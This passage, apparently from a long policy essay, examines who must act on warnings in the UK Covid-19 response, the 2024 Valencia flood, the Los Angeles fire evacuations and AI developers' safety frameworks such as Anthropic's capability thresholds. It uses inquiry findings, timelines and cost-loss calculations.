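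Northern Ireland's officials made the best case for that defence. Denis McMahon, who headed the executive's central office from 2021, said that in a small place "everybody knows everybody else", so he could get them all into one room. The chief medical officer, Michael McBride, likewise said that people working in the system knew how its parts fitted together. Officials who know each other can make up for a bad organisation chart, but only while the same people stay in their jobs. Hallett preferred a simpler structure because it would show who was responsible for getting the work done.

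Northern Ireland also had no ministers between January 2017 and January 2020, after its power-sharing government collapsed. Civil servants kept services running but could not make decisions that the law reserved for ministers. The plans still had owners, but some of them no longer had the authority to make decisions. About 46 meetings of the council of ministers from both parts of Ireland did not take place.

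### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

Officials rehearsed for both a coronavirus and an influenza pandemic in 2016. In February, Public Health England, then the national public health agency, ran the smaller rehearsal, Exercise Alice, which asked participants to respond to a simulated large outbreak of MERS in England. Participants identified a need for enough protective equipment and staff trained to use it, better ways to follow up patients' contacts, and a paper comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. These needs all became urgent in 2020. The government did not release the exercise report until 2021, so for five years few people outside the system could ask whether its findings had been acted on.

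Exercise Cygnus ran from 18 to 20 October 2016. Its scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, with up to half the population affected and 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths expected. The more than 950 participants came from the health department, 12 other departments, the health service, eight local resilience forums and six prisons. Ministers and officials held simulated meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee.

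Public Health England's report concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Organisations had their own plans, but nobody had an overview of how they fitted together. Participants doubted that social care could take in the patients whom hospitals would need to discharge. The report also called for a better understanding of how the public would react, changes to the law that officials could prepare in advance, and ways to find extra staff and equipment quickly.

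The report on Exercise Cygnus, the government's 2016 pandemic flu exercise, made 22 detailed recommendations. In 2017 the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, led jointly by the Cabinet Office and the health department, to act on them. The board made some progress, including a draft pandemic bill that officials drew on when they wrote the emergency legislation of March 2020. But from late 2018 the government moved staff to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, and much of the pandemic work stopped. By June 2020, eight of the 22 recommendations were complete.

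Completing all 22 recommendations from Exercise Cygnus would not have given Britain a good plan for Covid-19. The exercise began after the virus had spread widely, so it could not test whether it could be contained. Extra capacity in social care would still have helped with either influenza or a coronavirus, and the paper on quarantine that Exercise Alice called for would have been useful in January 2020. Moving staff to Brexit planning may have been a reasonable choice at the time, but no rule required anyone to make that choice openly. Such a rule could, for example, have required a minister to tell Parliament which recommendations were still open after a year and why.

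### From warning to decision in early 2020

Doctors in Wuhan, China, detected a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in late December 2019. Scientists had an effective test by mid-January. COBR first met about the virus on 24 January, but the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair one of these meetings until 2 March. The government ordered people to stay at home on 23 March.

The inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, judged that the response of all four UK governments was often "too little, too late". Healthcare Management's *UK did 'too little, too late', says Covid Inquiry* reports that the inquiry found the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of the governments' own actions and omissions. The inquiry also cited modelling in which a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That estimate depends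 on assumptions about how people would have behaved, so it is better evidence that locking down a week earlier would have saved lives than of the exact number.

A week matters so much because infections multiply. The lead-time formula used for the arsenic plant assumed a steady rise. If the number of cases doubles at a regular interval, the formula becomes:

lead time = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ trigger)

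In March 2020, cases in Britain doubled about every three days. At that rate, a hypothetical tracing service that can handle 800 new cases a day would reach capacity just over a day after a trigger set at 75% of capacity, the level that gave enough warning at the arsenic plant. A trigger at half of capacity would leave three days. If expanding the service takes three weeks, cases will double seven times in the meantime, so the expansion has to start at 800 ÷ 2⁷, or about six cases a day. Six cases a day look trivial, and a country that tests few people may not find them, so a useful trigger has to rely on evidence from abroad.

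Britain's actual tracing service was quickly overwhelmed. A further inquiry report, on testing and tracing, appeared in November 2026. According to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*, the inquiry found that Britain had no widespread system of testing, tracing or isolation for several months after scientists had a working test. In March 2020 the government gave up testing and tracing in the community because it lacked tests, equipment and laboratory capacity. Ministers later built a system that the inquiry called extremely effective, but at first they did not know what testing capacity public and private laboratories already had. A named official could have compiled a list of that capacity in any ordinary year, at little cost.

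UK Government (2026), the reply to the second report, acknowledges a "failure to respond quickly enough" and sets out who should manage the next pandemic. COBR would handle the first phase, and a taskforce in the Cabinet Office could then take over. The cabinet secretary would appoint a senior official to lead the taskforce. By default, one committee of ministers would decide strategy and another would oversee operations. The government also agreed to make formal arrangements for someone to cover for a prime minister who cannot work, as happened when Johnson was in hospital with Covid-19 in April 2020.

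These changes make it clearer who decides, but not when they must. None of the second report's 19 recommendations requires ministers to decide within a fixed time once a specified condition is met, so ministers could follow all of them and still delay a decision while waiting for better data.

### What the government accepted

The first report made ten recommendations. The government "broadly" agreed with them in its January 2025 reply (UK Government, 2025), but the details differ considerably from what Hallett asked for. The table covers the recommendations most directly related to responsibility and follow-through, with deadlines from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*.

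| Recommendation | Reply in January 2025 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single ministerial committee on preparedness, chaired by the government's leader or deputy leader | Agreed, and pointed to a committee that the prime minister had created in July 2024 | The government declared the recommendation closed in mid-2025 |
| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Agreed to regular exercises, but did not commit to the interval | Three phases of an exercise took place in autumn 2025 |
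| A published report within three months of each exercise | Agreed to publish findings from the largest exercises, but said this could take 12 months | The government had promised the 2025 exercise's report for winter 2026 |
| A published action plan within six months, naming who will do what | Cited guidance that recommends agreeing a plan within six months, but did not promise to publish one | Some early findings had gone into a pandemic strategy published in March 2026 |
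| An independent statutory body to assess preparedness, with an interim version within a year | Accepted the need for independent advice and put off the decision | The government had refused to create the body and was setting up expert panels instead |

The first of these shows how much can depend on who declares a finding closed. The new committee, the National Security Council (Resilience), brings together the ministers concerned, including the health secretary. Its chair is the chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister who was neither the government's leader nor its deputy leader when the committee began. The same recommendation gave the government until July 2026 to cut back the groups beneath the committee. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) marked the whole recommendation closed a year before that deadline. It described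 stronger governance for each catastrophic risk but listed no groups that ministers had abolished.

Ministers refused outright to abolish the lead department model, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. They argued that a department with daily responsibility for a sector has the contacts and knowledge that planning needs, and that duplicating its work in the Cabinet Office would cause confusion. This is a fair argument for leaving the health department in charge of hospital plans. As a compromise, the Cabinet Office now "co-leads" each whole-system risk. This keeps a single department from working in isolation, but each leader may wait for the other to act.

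The Cabinet Office has also written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, with "indicative thresholds" for taking over the response. These thresholds are the closest thing in the British system to the triggers that mines and nuclear stations use. However, the prime minister still has discretion over whether to move to a centrally led response, so reaching a threshold does not by itself require anyone to act. The plans are not public, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the thresholds would be reached early enough.

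The expert panels that replace the statutory body have some strengths. Someone from outside government chairs each one, its members can read plans and interview officials, and the government has promised to publish their conclusions and what it did in response, except for classified material. Independent experts carried out a pilot review in December 2025, according to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), and the panels were due to begin regular work in April 2026. But the Cabinet Office instructs the academy that convenes them, and a later government could end them without asking Parliament. The government answers that it already has independent scrutiny from the National Audit Office, which audits its spending, and from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, both of which existed before 2020.

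### Exercise Pegasus

The government described Exercise Pegasus as the largest pandemic simulation in UK history. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, public agencies and local resilience forums (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 16th September 2025*, 2025). The three main days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, covered the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it and efforts to limit its effects.

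The organisers chose a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025), so participants could not simply follow an influenza plan. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or a form of paralysis. The exercise began when the disease emerged, so participants could also practise containment, which Cygnus had skipped. It also tested parts of the new taskforce, with liaison officers from the devolved governments.

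The results of Pegasus are mostly unknown. The best public evidence comes from Exercise Solaris, a tabletop rehearsal that local forums held beforehand. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reported that feedback from 17 forums described "widespread and repeated uncertainty" about decision-making, which participants thought would undermine timely action in a real pandemic. They also complained of inconsistent guidance and too few resources. This feedback doesn't show that Pegasus went badly, since rehearsals are meant to find such problems, but the main complaint resembles the one Hallett had made a year earlier.

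The inquiry's timetable would have required a report on the three autumn phases by the end of January 2026 and an action plan by the end of April. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that a final phase, on recovery, would follow in the summer, according to Westminster Brief. The government does not appear to have published the exercise report by early December 2026, 13 months after the last of the main days. It could have published separate findings on the first three phases, even though it can argue that the exercise was not over until the recovery phase. The people who need to fix problems with containment gain nothing by waiting for the recovery phase.

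### Tracking the recommendations

A British public inquiry cannot force a government to carry out its recommendations. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asks for a public reply within six months of each report and says it will monitor what follows, according to its *Inquiry sets out 2026 schedule*. The government met that deadline for the first two reports. The last three reports are due in the first half of 2027, and the inquiry cannot continue monitoring once it has finished its work.

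Since November 2025 the government has published the recommendations, its replies and its progress on an online dashboard. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 25th March 2026* (2026) records a minister's promise to track the commitments on the second report there too. This is a clear improvement on Cygnus, whose unfinished recommendations the public could not see.

The dashboard's categories were poorly chosen at its launch. The user guide, the UK Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard* (2025), defined a recommendation as "open" if work was under way and "closed" if the government had fully implemented it. Neither category fitted a recommendation that ministers had rejected, such as abolishing lead departments. The guide also did not mention a deadline, a named official or an outside check before an entry could change from open to closed. The Cabinet Office redesigned the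 dashboard in November 2026, according to its page *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025, since updated).

Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK runs its own *Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*, which rates the government's work on each recommendation as on track, making moderate progress, making little progress or rejected. The group campaigns for full implementation, so it is not neutral, but it has no reason to close an entry before the work is done. According to Nation.Cymru's *Wales to face fresh scrutiny over lessons learned from Covid*, Wales has chosen a more formal check, an independent panel that will examine whether Welsh bodies have implemented the inquiry's recommendations and the lessons of earlier exercises. The panel aims to finish by March 2029, more than four and a half years after Hallett's first report. Opposition politicians wanted a judge with the power to compel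 witnesses.

### Detailed triggers or flexible capacity

There is a serious case against putting much effort into detailed pandemic plans. Scientists estimate that about 750,000 undiscovered viruses in mammals and birds could infect people and cause epidemics. Nobody can write a table of triggers for each, and a detailed plan for the wrong disease can do harm by creating false confidence. On this view, money is better spent on things that help in almost any outbreak, such as laboratories, spare hospital beds, trained staff and good data. The UK Government argued similarly when it defended its worst-case scenarios as a suitable benchmark for building "generic response capabilities". The health department has also begun to organise its plans by how a disease spreads (through the air, by mouth, through blood or sex, by contact, or by insects and other carriers) instead of by its name.

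In March 2020, Britain's laboratories could not have carried out an order to test everyone with symptoms. The inquiry's testing report found that Germany, Singapore and Australia were better prepared and had markedly lower death rates in the first six months. Those countries differ from Britain in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap was due to testing.

Someone has to activate flexible capacity when it is needed. Britain had unused laboratories in early 2020, but officials were slow to find out about them and bring them in. Flexible capacity also competes for money every year with services that people are using now, so it is easy to cut if nobody has to answer for its condition.

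Planners can write a trigger without knowing which disease will set it off. For example, a plan could give the head of the health security agency seven days to sign contracts with private laboratories, order test materials and begin recruiting contact tracers once a new respiratory virus is spreading from person to person in two countries. Covid-19 met that condition by the end of January 2020, more than seven weeks before the stay-at-home order. SARS, swine flu and MERS would have met it too, so Britain would have paid for at least three mobilisations between 2002 and 2015 that proved largely unnecessary. Letting the agency cancel the contracts after a month would reduce that cost.

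## Public warnings: the Valencia flood and the Los Angeles fires

A flood or wildfire can leave only hours or minutes for a warning, and the information it relies on usually comes from several bodies. One forecasts the rain, another measures the rivers and a third answers emergency calls, so a plan has to specify who combines this information and warns the public. In the Spanish province of Valencia, the regional government sent its alert to mobile phones at 20:11 on 29 October 2024, when water already filled streets, garages and ground floors. The flood killed 233 people, according to Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026).

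### From the red warning to the phone alert

The storm was a DANA, the Spanish term for an isolated low-pressure system high in the atmosphere. The national weather agency, AEMET, had warned of it since 25 October, according to The Star's *Spain's flood disaster was its worst in recent history* (2024). The best record of the day's messages is a log from Spain's environment ministry, MITECO (2024). The ministry is a party to the dispute over the flood, but some of the log's entries do not help its case. The flows in the table are for the Poyo, a ravine that runs from the hills around Chiva through towns just south of Valencia city.

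| Time | What happened | Flow in the Poyo (cubic metres a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 07:36 | AEMET issues a red warning, its highest, for part of the province and later extends it | |
| 12:07 | The river authority emails the region's emergency staff | 264 at 11:40, rising |
| About 12:30 | The region's coordination centre tells people to keep away from riverbanks and ravines | |
| 13:42 | Second email | 120 at 13:20, falling |
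| 15:04 | Third email | 56 at 14:35, falling |
| 16:13 | Fourth email, the last about the Poyo's flow for two and a half hours | 29 at 15:50, falling |
| 16:26–18:28 | Gauges at Chiva and on the Poyo generate seven heavy-rain notices | Rising sharply from 17:00; back to the midday level by 17:30 |
| 18:43 | Fifth email | 1,686 at 18:40, rising |
| 18:55 | The water sweeps the flow gauge away | 2,282 |
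| About 19:00 | The Poyo is flooding the town of Paiporta | |
| 20:11 | The region sends the phone alert | |

The 17:30 and 18:55 entries come from a press release, MITECO's *Sucesión de hechos de la mañana del 29 de noviembre* (2024).

The afternoon readings were misleading. By 15:50 the Poyo's flow had fallen almost 90% from its midday level, and emergency staff had other rivers to worry about. The Magro had overflowed at Utiel, farther inland, around noon, according to Orain (2025), and at 18:05 the river authority reported that a dam on it was in danger of failing. Meanwhile, the Poyo's flow rose almost eightyfold in about three hours. The river authority's three levels of flow notice gave no extra time because it sent all three in a single email, at midday and again at 18:43.

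Most of the red weather warnings were due to expire at around 18:00, and at midday the regional president, Carlos Mazón, said the storm should weaken at about that time. AEMET extended one warning to 20:00. Its forecasters called two regional numbers at 18:09 and 18:10 to explain, but nobody answered. Two hours earlier, the region had called AEMET twice without getting through because the forecaster was on another call.

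By then, many people were already caught in the flood. The region's emergency line received 19,821 calls that day, peaking at around 17:00, according to Onda Cero's *Macrocausa de la DANA*. More than 50 people died in Paiporta. A resident told the NZ Herald that his grandfather had drowned before the alert arrived.

Some people who could act without asking anyone acted early. The mayor of Utiel saw violent rain at 6 a.m., consulted neighbouring mayors and closed the schools. The University of Valencia had suspended its activities by about noon. Closing a school needs only local knowledge, but a resident of Paiporta could not see the floodwater coming down the ravine from Chiva.

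### Who could raise the level and send the alert

Valencia's flood plan starts with a pre-emergency, which El Periódico de Ceuta describes as the usual Spanish response to an orange or red weather warning. In 2018, a red warning in the region meant 180 millimetres of rain in 12 hours or 90 in one hour (March Leuba's slides, *Episodios de lluvias en la Comunitat Valenciana*, 2018). During a pre-emergency, the regional coordination centre informs town councils and emergency services, and can add a hydrological alert if rivers are rising.

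The emergency phase has four situations, which also appear in the national plan, BOE's *Plan de Protección Civil ante el riesgo de inundaciones*. Situation 0 means flooding is imminent. Situations 1 and 2 cover floods in progress, and Situation 2 applies when they exceed local resources. In Situation 3, the interior minister in Madrid declares an emergency of national interest and takes command. The central government did not do this in Valencia, and the region did not ask it to.

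The region's coordination centre declares the levels below that, as its deputy director of emergencies, Jorge Suárez, explained in a presentation (Suárez Torres, in *Planes de Emergencia y ayudas tras la catástrofe*). Town councils must watch their own watercourses, warn residents and, if necessary, evacuate them before the water arrives. A regional law in the official gazette, BOE (2010), gives "single command" to the regional minister for emergencies, who on 29 October was Salomé Pradas. The region could also send messages to every mobile phone in an area through ES-Alert, a system AEMET cannot use.

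Someone was therefore legally responsible for the hazard and had the authority to warn people. But on the day, Pradas was working through the Cecopi, a coordination committee of officials from the region, the central government and the river authority. The region's emergencies minister has argued in Comarcal CV that the central government's delegate jointly directed this committee. However, the investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, wrote in a ruling reported by Crónica Económica that the committee's coordinating role was separate from the power to warn the public, which belonged to the region alone.

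### The argument over the message

Pradas at first said publicly that an official had told her at 20:00 that ES-Alert existed. She also told the court that technical staff were responsible for the message. According to RTVE's *La jueza de la dana pide al Tribunal Superior de Justicia valenciano* (2026), a recording from about 19:00 contradicts both statements, because in it she asks for the emergency number and the regional broadcaster to be added to the text. A former senior official in her department testified that the department had long known about the system.

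Suárez told the court that the message was delayed because the committee debated whether to tell people to stay indoors and replaced words that seemed too Catalan (Ballester, 2026, *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón*). In December 2025 the judge obtained a discarded first draft that ordered people to stay inside, whereas the version sent at 20:11 only advised them to avoid travelling. While the committee was discussing protective measures, Mazón's chief of staff, José Manuel Cuenca, sent Pradas a message opposing confinement. Cuenca says his comments were not binding orders.

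The committee could have sent a short message telling people to leave garages and go upstairs, then continued arguing about confinement. The argument was reasonable, because confinement is a serious step and an order to stay home can be dangerous for someone in a ground-floor flat.

### The dispute over river data

Regional officials blame an "information blackout" by central government agencies. MITECO's own log supports part of this complaint, since the river authority sent no email about the Poyo's flow between 16:13 and 18:43, when the ravine became deadly. The authority's president, Miguel Polo, was taking part in the committee's meeting. According to El Español's *La causa judicial de la dana* (2026), he later admitted that he had given no warning although it was his job.

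The central government replies that river authorities measure water and regions warn people. The seven rain notices are in its log, and Spain's Real Academia de Ciencias notes that emergency managers can consult the river gauges directly in real time. The region also had its own emergency calls. It therefore had ways to learn about the flood other than the missing emails, though this does not explain Polo's silence.

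Missing data cannot explain the last part of the delay. The region sent the alert 88 minutes after receiving the 18:43 email, which reported a flow more than six times as high as the one that had led to a public warning at midday.

Testimony suggests that the regional technicians and the river authority each expected the other to interpret the readings. The technicians assumed that the authority would alert them if the flow rose, while the authority's staff said that interpreting the data was the technicians' job. Few people were watching the ravine itself. Fire commanders had withdrawn their crews from it before 15:00, and the region had not deployed its environmental officers. The river authority's wardens told the judge that their job was to assess damage after floods, although El Español points out that their duties include monitoring rising water.

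A written trigger could have settled who had to issue the warning. Suppose a duty officer had to send a phone alert within 15 minutes of a dangerous flow, the same limit US nuclear stations have for notifying local authorities. If the 15 minutes had started with the 18:43 email, the alert would have gone out by 18:58, about when Paiporta was flooding. If they had started when the gauge returned to its midday level at 17:30, the alert would have gone out by 17:45, almost two and a half hours before the real one, but the officer would have needed to watch the gauge instead of waiting for an email.

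### The court case and the parliamentary inquiries

Two years after the flood, the court had not decided whether anyone was criminally responsible. The judge, Ruiz Tobarra, had heard 690 people and had two formal suspects, Pradas and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso. Both say that a lack of information from central government bodies hampered the response. Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios* (2026) reported that in October 2026 she found "clear signs" that deaths in La Torre, a district of Valencia city, could have been avoided. She has extended the investigation to 30 April 2027, and it could go on longer.

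The judge also wanted to investigate Mazón, who had spent nearly five hours at a restaurant that afternoon. In February 2026 she described successive negligence by Argüeso, Pradas and Mazón, and argued that a superior could and should have supervised subordinates (Ballester, 2026, *La jueza de la dana pide al TSJCV que investigue a Mazón*). Because Mazón was still a member of the regional parliament, only the region's high court could open a case against him. It refused in March and again in April. The court held that the presidency did not automatically make him criminally responsible for citizens' safety, and found no solid evidence that he had taken part in the decision on the alert.

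It also questioned whether the late alert had caused the deaths. To convict anyone, prosecutors will have to connect the delay to particular victims, some of whom might have died even with an earlier warning. This is much harder than showing that the alert should have gone out sooner. Cuenca deleted his messages from that day, and US authorities told the judge they could not recover them. She is still trying to find out whom he wrote to and when.

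Politicians have done less to settle the facts. The regional parliament adopted a 126-page report on 17 June 2026 with the votes of the conservative People's Party, which governs the region, and the far-right Vox. The report blames the central government and criticises the region only for a lack of leadership in demanding river data, according to Infobae's *El PP y Vox certifican en solitario el cierre de la comisión* (2026). The committee heard 32 people, a third of those on its list, but not Pradas or Argüeso. Central government representatives refused to appear, saying they had no legal duty to (Europa Press' *Les Corts dan luz verde con los votos del PP y Vox*).

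Both houses of the national parliament had their own inquiries, but these ended without conclusions when the prime minister called an early election for 29 November 2026 (Infobae, *El final de la legislatura deja sin efecto las comisiones parlamentarias*, 2026). The lower house had not finished questioning witnesses about the emergency, let alone the reconstruction.

Spain has issued a new directive on flood planning, BOE (2026), which sets minimum standards for every region's plan, including its warning systems. Common standards should make plans easier to compare, but they will speed up warnings only if each region also decides which reading requires an alert and who must send it.

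### Los Angeles County: who could order people to leave

Two large wildfires broke out in Los Angeles County on 7 January 2025, the Palisades Fire on the coast and the Eaton Fire inland near Altadena. They killed 31 people and destroyed more than 16,000 buildings. The county's elected supervisors ordered an outside review three weeks later and chose McChrystal Group, a consultancy led by a retired general, according to LA County's *McChrystal Group Selected to Conduct After-Action Review* (2025).

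During evacuations in Los Angeles County, fire commanders judged where the fire was heading, sheriff's deputies moved people out, and the Office of Emergency Management handled alerts. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) concluded that outdated policies had left it unclear who had the authority to order an evacuation and who was responsible for each step. It also found too few staff and unreliable communications. Fox LA's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* also reports a gap in responsibility for telling residents to prepare when dangerous weather is forecast but no fire has started.

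The Palisades Fire began in daylight. California Insider, summarising the findings, reported that responders had equipment in place and had already tested their evacuation strategy. The Eaton Fire began after dark in extreme wind. The Los Angeles Times reported that eastern Altadena received evacuation orders that evening, but the area west of Lake Avenue received none until about 3:25 a.m., some nine hours after the fire started. Eighteen of the 19 people killed in the Eaton Fire died in western Altadena.

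According to the review, fire staff suggested around midnight that the county evacuate the foothills, including Altadena. The order for western Altadena came more than three hours later. Some delay may have been unavoidable, because high winds had grounded aircraft and left commanders with a poor view of the fire's edge. But a plan can attach a deadline to a recommendation to evacuate, since the recommendation is an observable event. For instance, an order could go out automatically after 15 minutes unless a named commander rejected the recommendation and recorded why.

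HeySoCal's *County report details after-action review of LA wildfire responses* reports that the review described a series of weaknesses but "did not identify points of failure". That may accurately describe how the response went wrong, but it is less useful to residents who want to know who should have ordered them to evacuate.

There is little evidence of improvement. In May 2026 the consultants wrote in a case study in *Forged in Fire* (Sutton, Treloar and colleagues, 2026) that their review had helped the county "transform" its approach to emergencies, but they were describing their own work to potential clients. The county has also received an investigation of the Eaton Fire from another consultancy, Citygate Associates. A better test would be how quickly the county issues an order after a recommendation in its next large fire.

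### How likely must the harm be?

Officials in both places had to decide how sure they needed to be before disrupting thousands of lives. Forecasters have a simple formula for this, the cost-loss rule. Let C be the cost of acting on a warning, L the loss that acting would avoid, and p the probability of the harm. Acting costs C whether or not the flood comes. Doing nothing costs L if it comes and nothing if it doesn't, or p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than C, which gives the rule:

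warn when p > C ÷ L

Suppose a warning closes shops and roads at a cost of €2 million, and would prevent €40 million in losses if a flood came. The warning is then justified when the probability of a flood is above 2 ÷ 40, or 5%. A real calculation would also have to put a value on lives.

| Probability of flood | Average avoidable loss without a warning | Cost of the warning | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
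| 2% | €0.8 million | €2 million | No warning |
| 5% | €2 million | €2 million | Equal |
| 10% | €4 million | €2 million | Warn |
| 30% | €12 million | €2 million | Warn |

A good policy can therefore produce many false alarms. If officials warn on 100 days that each have a 10% chance of flooding, about 90 of the warnings will be false, but the warnings will cost €200 million and avoid about €400 million in losses.

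Officials can often wait for another reading, an option the table leaves out, but waiting shortens the lead time. Suppose an hour's wait would show for certain whether the flood was coming, but would also make half of the €40 million impossible to save. Waiting then costs nothing if there is no flood. If there is one, it costs the €20 million that officials can no longer save plus €2 million for the late warning. The average cost of waiting is therefore p × €22 million, so warning at once, which costs €2 million, is cheaper whenever p is above 2 ÷ 22, or about 9%. Between 5% and 9%, it makes sense to wait for the reading. The 9% threshold would be lower for a faster flood.

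The threshold also depends on what the message tells people to do. If telling people to leave garages and go upstairs costs €200,000 and avoids €20 million in losses, the threshold is 1%. If a full evacuation costs €10 million and avoids €40 million in losses, the threshold is 25%. A plan can give each instruction its own trigger, so that people are told to go upstairs while officials are still discussing an evacuation.

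### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

The rule treats each warning separately, but people remember the previous one. On 29 October, a phone alert triggered by the Poyo's midday flow would have gone out hours before the deadly surge, but the water fell in between. Some residents might then have paid less attention to a second message. Madrid's regional government had used ES-Alert before a storm in September 2023. The rain largely spared the capital, where many people complained about the alert, but caused deadly floods in the south-west of the region, so the same message was a false alarm for some and accurate for others.

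Most research on this "cry wolf" effect concerns American tornadoes, and the results conflict. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different false-alarm rates, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths per tornado were 12% to 29% higher, other things being equal. This is some of the strongest evidence for the effect because it is based on deaths instead of what people say they would do. But it does not show directly that people ignored warnings, and areas with more false alarms may differ in ways the statistics did not capture.

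Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, also found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although residents' own estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and found no link between a county's actual false-alarm rate and whether people took shelter. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

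Hurricanes give people more time to decide. For *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) interviewed South Carolina residents who had been told to evacuate for two hurricanes in 1996, both of which came ashore in North Carolina instead. The first false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time. Because the study covered only two storms in one season, it is weak evidence of how people would respond after ten false alarms.

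An alert sent to the wrong people may damage trust more than a warning of a flood that narrowly misses. On 9 January 2025, two days after the Los Angeles fires began, an evacuation warning meant for residents near the smaller Kenneth Fire went to nearly 10 million people across the county. Most of them were never in danger from that fire, so the message gave them a reason to distrust the alert system.

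How officials word a warning may matter as well. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. They followed advice less when it had produced many false alarms, but a small reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. Deciding whether to salt roads in an experiment is very different from deciding whether to flee a flood, but a probability does let people see that a warning can be reasonable even if nothing happens.

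Officials can also adjust the cost-loss rule for lost trust. If past false alarms made enough people ignore the warning to remove a quarter of its benefit, L in the first example would fall from €40 million to €30 million. The threshold would rise from 5% to 6.7%, still far below certainty.

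## AI developers' safety frameworks

AI developers have to plan for harms that have mostly not happened yet, such as an amateur making a biological weapon with an AI model's help. They test each new model to judge what people could do with it, or what it could do on its own, because no instrument measures this danger the way a river gauge measures a flood. They set out their plans in safety frameworks, which are published policies that state what a company will do about severe risks as its models become more capable. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards.

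Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, first proposed such frameworks, as OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document about OpenAI's legal duties.

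### If-then commitments

In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became the first company to publish a safety framework. Under its if-then commitments, the company must have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of ability. For example, a model that could help people make dangerous weapons would need stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had wanted a way to handle risks that did not exist when it wrote the framework but could emerge quickly.

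People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. They can also agree on this before a particular model is ready, when nobody yet knows how much a delay would cost. For much the same reason, Cliff wanted mines to review their triggers only in normal conditions.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it better understood more capable models.

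The first version also provided some lead time, because Anthropic's testing was supposed to leave a sixfold margin in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) before a threshold. Effective compute grows exponentially, as infections do, so the lead-time formula used for the pandemic also gives the time this margin lasts.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold annual growth as an illustration. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, growth would be 81-fold a year (9 × 9) and the margin would last about five months.

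Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because its methods could not predict it with confidence. It also admitted then to some small lapses, which it still lists on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). In one, a round of tests finished three days after the policy's three-month deadline. The company responded by extending the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed tests. The three-day delay did no harm, but doubling the interval uses up more of the lead time.

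### Claude Opus 4 and the "cannot rule out" trigger

A more important change in October 2024 required Anthropic to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold, instead of waiting for the model to fail a test chosen in advance. If it could not make that case, even because the results were unclear, it had to apply the stronger safeguards. TEPCO, by contrast, had treated uncertainty about its tsunami estimate as a reason to wait.

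The rule took effect with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025. The threshold concerned helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but it could not rule that out, though it had done so for every earlier model. In one trial, participants with Opus 4's help scored about two and a half times as high on planning how to acquire a biological weapon as participants with only the internet.

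Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. These included tighter security around the weights, as well as classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Waiting for certainty can therefore delay action, as could waiting to confirm a reading at the arsenic plant.

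OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, including its Astra model in August 2026.

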